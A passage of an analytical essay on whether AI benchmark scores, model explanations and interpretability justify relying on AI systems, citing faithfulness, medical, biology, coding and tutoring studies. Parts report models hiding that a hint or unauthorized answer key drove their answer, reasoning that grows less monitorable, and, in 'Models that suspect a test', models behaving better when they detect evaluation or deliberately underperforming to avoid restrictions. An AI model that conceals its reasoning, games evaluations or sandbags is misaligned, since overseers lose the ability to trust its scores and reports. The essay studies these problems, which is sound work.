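| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A data tag gives it as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| It comes from unauthorized access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

These rates are much higher than Anthropic's, but the two studies aren't comparable. Both tested DeepSeek-R1, whose rate was 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in the newer one. Young suggests that the newer study used more explicit hints and a more lenient judge, and that the model itself may have changed.

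The faithfulness rate depends heavily on how the replies are scored. Young also scored the same replies with a program that searched for key phrases and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. For the professor hint, this method gave a faithfulness rate of 97.3%, while the judge gave 53.9%. The program counted any mention of what the professor believed, whereas the judge had to decide whether the answer depended on it. If a model mentions the professor's belief, says it will solve the problem independently and then reaches the professor's wrong answer, it would pass with the program but might well fail with the judge. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by the other.

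Models may also have failed to mention some hints because the hints didn't influence them, since a model can switch answers by chance. The sixth kind of hint, which only moved the wrong answer to position A, gives a rough idea of how often this happens, because the position shouldn't matter much. Models switched to that answer 186 times in about 6,000 attempts. If 186 of the 650 switches after the "earlier conversation" hint also happened by chance, the faithfulness rate for that hint would rise from 35.5% to about 50%. For the unauthorized answer key, where models switched far more often, it would rise only from 79.4% to about 84%.

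Even when a model admits in its reasoning that a hint decided its answer, a user who reads only the final reply may never learn this. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final replies. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93.0% of its reasoning traces and in none of its replies. Young calls this suppression, which seems too strong, since a final reply may be too short to mention the hint.

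*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks too, where no artificial hints had been planted. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two questions whose answers should differ, and supports it with different reasoning each time. Models that reason at length before answering were more faithful, but not entirely.

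### Using an explanation to predict the next answer

Hint tests catch failures, but a model can pass one without giving a useful explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) also worry in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that models will stop failing these tests as they get better at avoiding such traps, even if their explanations don't improve. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5: "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

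Their alternative starts from what an explanation is for. If a model says that it predicted heart disease because of a patient's age, an observer should be better able to guess what it will say about a similar patient who is much younger. The team gave 18 models short descriptions of people from seven datasets and asked for a yes-or-no judgment and an explanation. Five other models then guessed how each model would answer a slightly different case, once with the explanation and once without. The score is:

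gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without)/(1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises the observers' accuracy from 80% to 86%, it has removed 6 of the 20 points of error, so the gain is 0.3. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37, so every model's explanations helped. They also helped more than explanations that other models wrote for the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. A model's explanations therefore seem to contain some information about its own decision-making that an outsider lacks.

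However, in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, an explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It stayed on course and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the team swapped the men and the women, the model swerved, contrary to that principle.

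This is good evidence that explanations are useful, but it isn't quite evidence that they are faithful. An explanation could help people predict a model's answers without describing how the model reaches them. For example, "she always orders the cheapest thing" may predict someone's lunch even if she chooses by calories. The tasks were also simple judgments based on a few facts, which are probably easier to explain than a diagnosis or legal advice.

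### Do explanations improve as scores rise?

The evidence is mixed, and much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test and models.

Some studies find that explanations become clearly more faithful as models get larger or more capable. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) changed a step in a model's written reasoning and checked whether the answer changed to match. The more capable the model, the more often it did (a correlation of 0.99 across 25 models). Small models' answers depended less on the written steps than larger models' answers did, even on problems where the small models got the steps right. So the correlation doesn't seem to arise only because a model that can't do the steps can't follow an edit to them. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models can change a text in a way that changes their own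 answer to it, and found that faithfulness rose by 11.9 percentage points with each doubling of model size.

Young's data point the same way, though less clearly. Across the 12 models, accuracy without hints correlated with the faithfulness rate at 0.69, but with so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. There were also large exceptions. QwQ-32B was 5.7 points more accurate than OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, but its faithfulness rate was 24.7 points lower. Model size explained almost none of the variation in faithfulness.

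Mayne and colleagues found that explanations improved with model size in two open model families but not among the proprietary models. They suggest that weak models explain themselves badly and that size stops mattering much once a model is moderately capable. This would account for many of the results above, since the positive findings include tiny models, such as one with 0.6 billion parameters.

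*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found less encouraging results for strong models. It tested 16 of them by deleting one sentence at a time from their reasoning. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, a deletion changed the answer less than 18% of the time, and the paper calls their reasoning "decorative". Models trained to reason through reinforcement learning depended more on their steps. The tasks were judging whether a text is positive or negative and solving school mathematics problems, which these models can probably do with little or no written reasoning. A deleted sentence may therefore have been true but unnecessary. Even so, someone who reads such reasoning to learn why the model gave its answer may be reading text that had little effect on it.

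The newest evidence suggests that this problem is growing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also notes that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, so people are less able to catch problems by reading it. A model that doesn't write out its reasoning leaves less to check, though it isn't giving false reasons. A higher score therefore seems to be a reasonable sign of better explanations among small models but a poor one among the leading models, where it may even go with less visible reasoning.

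### Looking inside the model

If a model's explanation of its answer is unreliable, researchers can try to examine its internal computations instead. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every neuron produces a number, and neurons with numbers far from zero generally affect the output most. If each neuron had one recognizable function, such as detecting references to Colorado, researchers could list the neurons behind an answer and see what information the model had used.

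The standard view has been that individual neurons mix too many things together to explain a model's answers. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) write in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that each neuron contributes to several features of the computation, and that its contribution depends on the context. One neuron in an early image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers therefore train a second model to separate the features, and study that model instead.

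In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this view rests on misread evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to establish that view. The essay counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, while nobody yet understands the remaining 2% to 4%. Cammarata attributes much of the apparent muddle to a neuron's job growing over time. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job, and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

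Two more technical studies followed in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialized parts of one model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of what each neuron does. Using the description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage. That test was fairly easy, because the comparison was with random text, and it isn't hard to tell a passage about Colorado from a random one. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

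*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines both what makes a neuron respond and what it adds to the output. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This is weaker than claiming that each neuron has only one job. One neuron adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. A description of the subjects that activate it would look muddled, even though it contributes the same name in both cases.

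*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports objections from several researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture.

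Even if Cammarata were right about every neuron, large models use far too many neurons for anyone to read their activations as an explanation. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep prediction error from rising more than 2.9%. Larger models generally needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. For a 100-token reply from the largest model, that is more than 28 million activations. A particular answer may depend on far fewer neurons, and inneratom-ai credits the research group Transluce with finding small sets that account for specific behavior.

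For now, neurons are more useful for narrower jobs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in modified models. None of this yet provides customers with a complete account, based on a commercial model's internals, of why it gave a particular answer.

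### When the answer comes with a proof

In mathematics, a correct answer can come with a justification that anyone can check. A model writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, as OpenAI's model did for many of its October results. A program then checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules.

A proof doesn't have to describe how the model found the result. The model may have guessed the result and invented its account of how it got there, but the theorem is still true. The oracle's paragraph about the mole was worthless because it neither described the oracle's method nor gave independent grounds for the diagnosis. A proof does give independent grounds, and for many purposes people need only reasons that justify an answer, not an explanation of how the system reached it.

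The checker doesn't test whether the formal theorem means what people think it means. If a file defined "prime" to include every odd number, a valid proof about "primes" would be about the wrong numbers, so somebody has to read the definitions and the final statement. A long formal proof may also leave mathematicians with little idea of why the theorem is true.

Something similar is possible for other questions that a computer program can solve. Young describes a method called Faithful CoT, in which a model translates a question into code, which is then run to get the answer. The written steps therefore produce the answer, although the translation may be wrong. But nobody can write a proof that a mole is cancerous, and Young notes that Faithful CoT doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning.

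### Is an explanation necessary at all?

If a hospital knew that a diagnostic system was always right, it would be strange to reject its diagnoses because the explanations that came with them were false. The philosopher Alex John London defends a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilizes mood. Medical theories about mechanisms are often incomplete or wrong, so London trusts careful tests of whether something works more than a good account of why. If a hospital chose a less accurate system because it was easier to explain, its patients would get worse diagnoses.

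The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin takes the opposite view for high-stakes decisions in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). Rudin objects to explanations that people add to an opaque model afterward. Such an explanation can't match the model completely, because then it would be the same as the model. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong about the other 10%, and a judge or doctor may not know which cases those are. Rudin wants models that people can read directly, and argues that they don't have to be less accurate. One of Rudin's examples is a short set of rules, using age, sex and past offenses, that predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts have used.

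London and Rudin disagree less than they seem to. London objects to giving up accuracy, so the argument about aspirin doesn't count against choosing a readable model that is equally accurate. Rudin's evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as a criminal record. Nobody has built a readable model that can do what a large language model does, so following Rudin's advice there would mean keeping language models out of the decision.

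Accuracy and explainability do conflict when the more accurate system is opaque. A well-known case supports Rudin's preference for readable models. Researchers predicting deaths from pneumonia found that their data made asthma look protective, because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. A model that learned this pattern could predict deaths accurately and still be dangerous if a hospital used it to decide whom to send home. With a readable model, a doctor could spot the mistake quickly.

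A defender of London can reply that the hospital would be using the model for a decision that nobody had tested it on. Accuracy at predicting deaths under existing care isn't evidence about what happens when that care changes. The remedy is to test the decision itself. Readable rules are also risky, since people easily mistake a correlation for a cause when they see it written down.

That reply is right about the testing, but reading the rules for a minute is more useful than it implies. A trial might reveal the asthma problem only after patients had been harmed. Reading the rules can't replace a trial, but it can reveal such a problem in time to prevent a bad one.

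The comparison with aspirin is also limited because a language model can give users a false account of how it works. London's argument can justify acting on the answers of a system that has proved accurate, but it gives no reason to believe the system's explanations. A doctor who believed the oracle's explanations might start judging moles by the wrong features. If a system is accurate but its explanations are unreliable, it may be safer to hide the explanations.

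London's standard is also harder to meet than it sounds. Doctors came to accept aspirin because of evidence from its use in patients, and a score on a fixed set of questions isn't evidence of that kind.

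## Whether a high score predicts success in use

Claim 5 is that a system's performance on a test carries over to real use. Testing this claim requires evidence from outside the benchmark, because even carefully checking the answer key and repeating the attempts can't show what happens when a worried patient or a new employee uses the system.

Deployability is fitness for a stated use, with stated users, in a stated setting, so a model can be fit for one job and unfit for another that looks similar. The café owner's system might be good enough to point out cups that a waiter should check, but not to control a machine that empties cold cups into the sink.

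Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts an outcome outside the test. A university can measure it for an entrance exam by comparing students' exam scores with their later grades. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) calls for the same check on AI agents and cites a review of 84 papers on evaluating them. The review found that 83% of the papers measured technical performance, 30% included any human-centered evaluation, and only 15% did both. Most of the papers therefore lack the two kinds of data needed for the comparison.

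### Why a real link can look weak

Even a good test can seem to predict badly if either measurement is noisy. Score repeatability is how closely a test's scores would agree if the same systems took an equivalent test again, on a scale from 0 to 1. Outcomes have a repeatability too. Two managers who rate the same employee often disagree, and they would probably disagree about an AI system as well. The effect on a correlation is:

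observed correlation = true correlation × √(score repeatability × repeatability of the outcome)

Suppose the ability a benchmark measures has a true correlation of 0.8 with usefulness at work. If benchmark scores have a repeatability of 0.9 and managers' ratings of usefulness have a repeatability of 0.5, the observed correlation will be 0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.5), or 0.54. Statisticians call this reduction attenuation. Someone who saw only the observed correlation might blame the benchmark, although most of the reduction comes from the low repeatability of the managers' ratings.

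A second problem arises when all the systems score about the same. Height helps enormously in basketball, but it is a much poorer guide to who is best among professionals, because nearly all of them are tall. This is range restriction. If r is the true correlation in a mixed group, and u is the spread of ability in a narrower group as a fraction of the original spread, the true correlation in the narrower group is:

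ru/√(1 − r² + r²u²)

If a buyer looks only at the leading models, whose abilities vary a quarter as much as those of all models, the true correlation falls from 0.8 to 0.32. The noise in the scores and ratings stays the same size, so it makes up more of the remaining differences. Score repeatability falls from 0.9 to 0.36, and the repeatability of the managers' ratings falls from 0.5 to 0.29. The observed correlation is therefore only about 0.10, even though ability affects success as much as before.

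On a saturated benchmark such as ARC-AGI-3, the order of the leading models is almost no guide to which would be most useful in an office. The test could still separate good models from bad ones, but buyers usually want help choosing among the good ones.

Researchers can use both formulas in reverse to estimate the true correlation, but it is easy to overcorrect. For decades psychologists put the correlation between intelligence tests and job performance at about 0.5, after correcting for noisy ratings and for range restriction (employers have records only of the people they hired). In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that many of the corrections for range restriction were too large, and reduced the estimate to about 0.3. *Intelligence tests are a weaker predictor of job performance than long believed* (Dolan, 2026) reports a newer synthesis of data on more than 109,000 workers, which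 found the tests less than half as predictive as the historical figures suggested. Anyone who reports a corrected correlation for AI benchmarks should therefore report the raw one too.

### Medical advice from chatbots

Much of the best evidence on claim 5 comes from experiments that gave people a model and measured how well they did. In an Oxford trial, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026).

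Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one about a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best response to each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in the UK to choose a response and name the conditions they had considered. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

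When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right response less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right response about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

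The transcripts show where the models' knowledge got lost. In conversation, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, often because the user hadn't told them enough. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information needed for a correct answer. Users then had to choose among the suggestions. The models offered 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were right. Users listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were right, so they did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. (Listing fewer conditions also lowers the chance of including a right one, which makes the gap look somewhat worse.)

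Some of the errors came from the models. Two users described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Bean, Payne and colleagues also tested whether scores on MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, would have predicted these failures. They used 236 MedQA questions on the relevant conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded in that scenario. This is strong evidence that a model's exam score is not a good estimate of how often its users will succeed.

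In the same study, MedQA scores were largely uncorrelated with users' results, but this is weaker evidence. The comparison was mostly between scenarios, such as whether people did better with headaches when their model did better on exam questions about headaches. If the 236 questions were spread evenly, each scenario had about two dozen, so an exam score of 80% would have a margin of error of about 16 points, which could hide a real link. The study also tested only three models, and all of them named a relevant condition more than 90% of the time, so it could show little about whether better models help people more.

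Simulated patients were no better than the exam at predicting how real people would do with the chatbots. The researchers had a language model play the patient and consult the same chatbots. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and did poorly on different scenarios. Their responses also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right response or all ten chose a wrong one.

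In some benchmarks, such as tau-bench, a language model plays the customer. Caban describes a study by Seshadri and colleagues that had real people from four countries play the customer in tau-bench's retail tasks. Simulated customers overstated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. Switching the model that played the customer changed an agent's success rate by as much as 9 points.

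The Oxford trial's percentages are out of date, since its participants used the chatbots in the autumn of 2024. The participants were also paid £2.25 to imagine being ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully, or panic. Newer models may be better at asking patients for missing details, but a developer can't establish that with another licensing exam, because the exam questions already contain the details.

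### Beginners in a biology laboratory

High scores can also overstate how dangerous a model is. Models have beaten experts on written tests of laboratory biology, so governments worry that they could help beginners make viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience.

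The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use the internet without AI, and the other half to use the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety filters off. The researchers had chosen these models for their scores on biology benchmarks.

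Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect, so it doesn't show that AI was no help. The researchers calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the difference.

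Other results favored AI. People with models were further ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, and they grew cells successfully about six days sooner. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may well have helped, but probably not by the large factor one might expect from systems that outscore experts.

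Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmark questions suit experts better than beginners. An expert writes the question in technical terms and can recognize a bad answer, while a beginner may not know what to ask. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so telling beginners to use AI more probably wouldn't have been enough. These findings don't set an upper limit on how much the much stronger models of late 2026 could help beginners.

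### Code that passes the tests

In both trials, the result depended on how a person used the model. In software development, the model can do the whole task itself, but a project's maintainers may reject work that passes a benchmark.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied this in March using SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark that OpenAI had just abandoned. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, from three of the benchmark's projects. They reviewed 296 fixes by five models, 265 of which had passed the automated tests. The maintainers weren't told whether a human or an AI had written each fix.

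On average, the models passed the tests on about 56% of the tasks, but the maintainers would have accepted their fixes on only about 21%. Some rejected fixes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, while others were badly written or didn't follow the project's conventions. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on almost the same number of tasks (61 and 60), but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

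Maintainers aren't a perfect standard either. METR mixed in 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Standards may have changed since, and the maintainers lacked some of their usual checking tools, but much of the difference is probably plain disagreement, the same kind of noise as in the managers' ratings. METR therefore reports the AI acceptance rate as a share of the human one, which narrows the gap between tests and maintainers from 35 points to 24. With only 47 human fixes, the 68% has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the gap could be anywhere from about 18 to 30 points. The gap is real, but METR's figure for it is rough.

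METR doesn't conclude that the models are incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, while a human developer would read the maintainer's comments and try again, and better instructions might fix many of the stylistic faults. METR says benchmarks are still useful for comparing models, but it objects to taking a score of 60% to mean that a model will resolve 60% of a project's issues.

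### Faster developers and slower reviews

Even a fix that a maintainer accepts is useful only if it saves somebody time. In early 2025, when the best models could solve about half of SWE-bench Verified on their own, METR ran an experiment in which experienced open-source developers did some of their tasks with AI and others without it. Using AI made them take 19% longer (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

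METR began a larger experiment that August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that this time AI had reduced the time taken by 18% for the ten developers who had also been in the first experiment, and by 4% for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero.

The true gains were probably bigger. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for that reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. METR believes AI was speeding developers up by early 2026, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

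Time saved may not be the right outcome to measure. In a survey of 349 technical workers that ended in April, METR (2026) distinguished speed from value. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour when it would have taken a week by hand. If the dashboard was never worth a week's work, the gain in value is much smaller than the gain in speed.

Other parts of the job can also limit the gains. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) analyzed 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. This let them compare changes at firms that had just adopted a tool with changes at firms that hadn't yet. Both coding assistants and agents made coding more productive, but software output rose less than expected from the extra coding. With agents, the bottleneck was code review. Reviews took longer and involved more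 comments, and reviewers sent more of the code back for changes. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) similarly reports that developers with AI wrote much more code, but their releases of new software didn't increase as much.

No coding benchmark could have predicted the size of that review bottleneck, because it depends on how many reviewers a firm has and how busy they are. A firm with spare reviewers might benefit far more from the same model.

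### Three trials of AI tutors

The importance of the setting is even more obvious in education, where three randomized trials reported in 2026 reached quite different results.

Google DeepMind found that eight weeks of teacher-led sessions with its Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores in Sierra Leone by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Google DeepMind equates this gain to more than a year of typical progress. Stronger students gained the most. *One Click Away*, by Oreopoulos and Low, covers 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used Khan Academy, an online learning site, with an AI tutor. The gains were small and similar to those Khan Academy produces without the tutor, which students seldom used. Liu and colleagues studied 30 instructors at an American university and found that access to an AI tutor lowered final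 grades by 0.37 standard deviations compared with other sections of the same course, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

The tutors, students and courses all differed, so these results don't contradict one another, but we can't tell which difference mattered. Teachers may have made the tutor effective in Sierra Leone, or a good tutor may help more where schools have fewer resources. Google DeepMind was also testing its own product. Still, no one could have predicted all three outcomes from a single score for "tutoring ability", and in Tennessee the tutor's quality would hardly have mattered because the students mostly didn't use it.

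### Do rankings carry over?

A defender of benchmarks can accept all of this and still argue that scores rank models correctly. If they do, a school that has decided to use an AI tutor should choose a high-scoring one, even if nobody knows how much it will help.

Models often keep their ranking when the test changes. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The accuracy of existing image classifiers fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their order hardly changed. Improvements on the old test came with similar or larger improvements on the new one. This was strong evidence against what many people had suspected, that years of competing on the same public images had produced classifiers that were good only at those images.

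Language models are a harder case, because some have been trained for a test far more than others. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) tested Hardt's proposed remedy on 61 language models and 24 benchmarks. Rankings of the models as released often differed between benchmarks, but they agreed much better once every model had received the same training for each benchmark. This suggests that models can be ranked fairly consistently by potential, although a buyer usually gets the model as released.

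These studies compare tests with other tests. There is less evidence about whether models that rank higher on tests are also more useful in practice, but some of it is encouraging. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to use either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone had the same task and an AI model, the study also avoided the problem of developers refusing to work without AI. But it was a pilot with one task, and the two models differed enough in ability that almost any benchmark would have ranked them correctly.

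Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, tested 35 model configurations on routine office tasks, such as extracting figures from spreadsheets and querying databases, and concludes that traditional rankings poorly predict performance on them. Some newer Llama and Qwen models did no better than their predecessors. Roig works for Kamiwaza, which was introducing its own benchmark as the alternative. The tasks were simulated, and the models were mostly open ones, with none of the leading commercial systems. Still, the tasks resemble office work much more than most exam questions do, so the result is a reason for caution about choosing a model by its rank on a general leaderboard.

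### Comparing scores with work

The most direct evidence would come from giving twenty or thirty models the same jobs in the same workplaces and correlating their results with their benchmark scores. Nobody seems to have published such a study in 2026. It would be expensive, and few managers would want their staff to use the weaker models.

The closest substitutes are tests made from real work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks from Epoch AI's office, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to find the relevant context and use tools, and staff judge the results by the standards they expect of human colleagues. The two best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks on average. In November, their successors still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

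The group gives several reasons why models do better on benchmarks than at real work. Benchmark designers often aim to separate new models from old ones rather than compare them with a competent person. They also prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test. The preference for easily graded tasks is probably the hardest problem to fix, because judging a research plan takes an expert's time, while a program can mark a multiple-choice answer at almost no cost.

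The Remote Labor Index tests AI on paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges count a project as a success only if the AI's work is at least as good as what a professional delivered. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index began. Part of the improvement may come from a better harness (the software around the model). The trend is still evidence against the idea that models improve only on artificial tests. But a model with excellent exam scores could still be far from replacing a freelancer, since even Fable 5 failed on more than four in five projects.

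Even benchmarks built from real work use tasks that someone selected, and a judge assesses the results instead of a client. A model that fails these tasks is unlikely to do well at the same jobs in practice. Passing them is much better evidence of success in use than a high exam score, but they don't test how the model copes when a client changes the brief halfway through.

### Models that suspect a test

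Predicting performance in use from test scores also assumes that a model behaves the same way in both settings. Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute have all reported that recent models often suspect they are being tested. If this suspicion changes what a model does, its score describes only how it behaves during tests. Similarly, Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run cleaner during them, so the results badly understated the cars' emissions on the road.

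Suppose a model follows a company's rules 99% of the time when it classifies a conversation as a likely test and 90% of the time when it doesn't. If it classifies 90% of test items this way, it will score 98.1%. If it classifies only 10% of real conversations this way, it will follow the rules 90.9% of the time. Violations would be nearly five times as common in use as in the test, even if every test item were marked correctly.

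The numbers are invented, and a model may identify a likely test without changing its behavior. The concern is greater for tests of honesty, caution or obedience, because a model may behave better when it judges that it is being watched. It has little obvious reason to solve an equation differently when it may be graded, though it could deliberately do badly if it predicted that a high score would lead to restrictions. A model may also mistake a real situation for a test and do something harmful on the assumption that nobody will be affected.

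Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, or compare a model's behavior when it writes that it may be in a test with its behavior when it doesn't. Neither method is a complete solution. A model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them, and the scenarios in which it mentions a test may differ from the rest in other ways too.

### Evidence from operation

An operating record avoids this problem because it counts what a system did in real use. Waymo's driverless cars have one of the largest. *Fortune* reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been.

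This is much better evidence for claim 5 than any driving test. It counts an outcome that people care about directly, on real streets, where the cars met many situations that no test designer would have thought of. It also compares the cars with the alternative, which a benchmark score usually doesn't do.

However, Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable. The evidence is also much stronger for injuries than for deaths, which are rare. American drivers cause very roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, even no deaths in 270 million miles would only show that the true rate was probably below 1.1 per 100 million, which is barely better than average.

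A good record in one setting also doesn't show that a system is reliable in another. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several of them entered a construction closure. The cars continued to drive on city streets, where their good record still applied. Similarly, the miles driven by an old version of the software are only indirect evidence about a new one. A language model that its developer replaces every few months may never build up a long record.

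A system has no operating record until someone puts it into use. Waymo's passengers and everyone else on the road were exposed to the risk while the company was still finding out how large it was.

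## When an institution may rely on a score

Waymo had to put its cars on the road before anyone could know how they would perform there. Most institutions that adopt AI also have to decide whether to rely on a system before the best evidence exists. Claim 6 is that an institution may rely on the system. Even if the other five claims are true, the institution still has to judge how much harm a mistake would do and whether the risk is worth taking.

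### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a willingness to rely on someone or something, and to be trustworthy is to deserve that reliance. Either can exist without the other. Drivers trusted Volkswagen's emissions figures, which were false, and some parents refuse safe vaccines because they don't trust them.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness* (2018) that aiming for more trust as such is a mistake. Trust is valuable when people place it well, and for that they need evidence of honesty, competence and reliability in the matter at hand. O'Neill has used the example of a teacher whom you might trust to teach small children to read but not to drive the school bus. Similarly, a model's high scores on medical exams don't by themselves show that a hospital can trust it to talk to patients.

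A benchmark score is some evidence of competence and, if the testers repeat the items, of reliability. It is hardly any evidence of honesty, here mostly the supplier's honesty about how it got the score. In December 2024 OpenAI advertised its o3 model partly by its score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. As *The Benchmark Trap* recounts, OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, the two organizations had kept this quiet until the launch, and they had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the problems. Outsiders therefore had less reason to believe the score than they had thought. But it may well have been right, so *The Benchmark Trap* goes too far when it says such behavior invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation.

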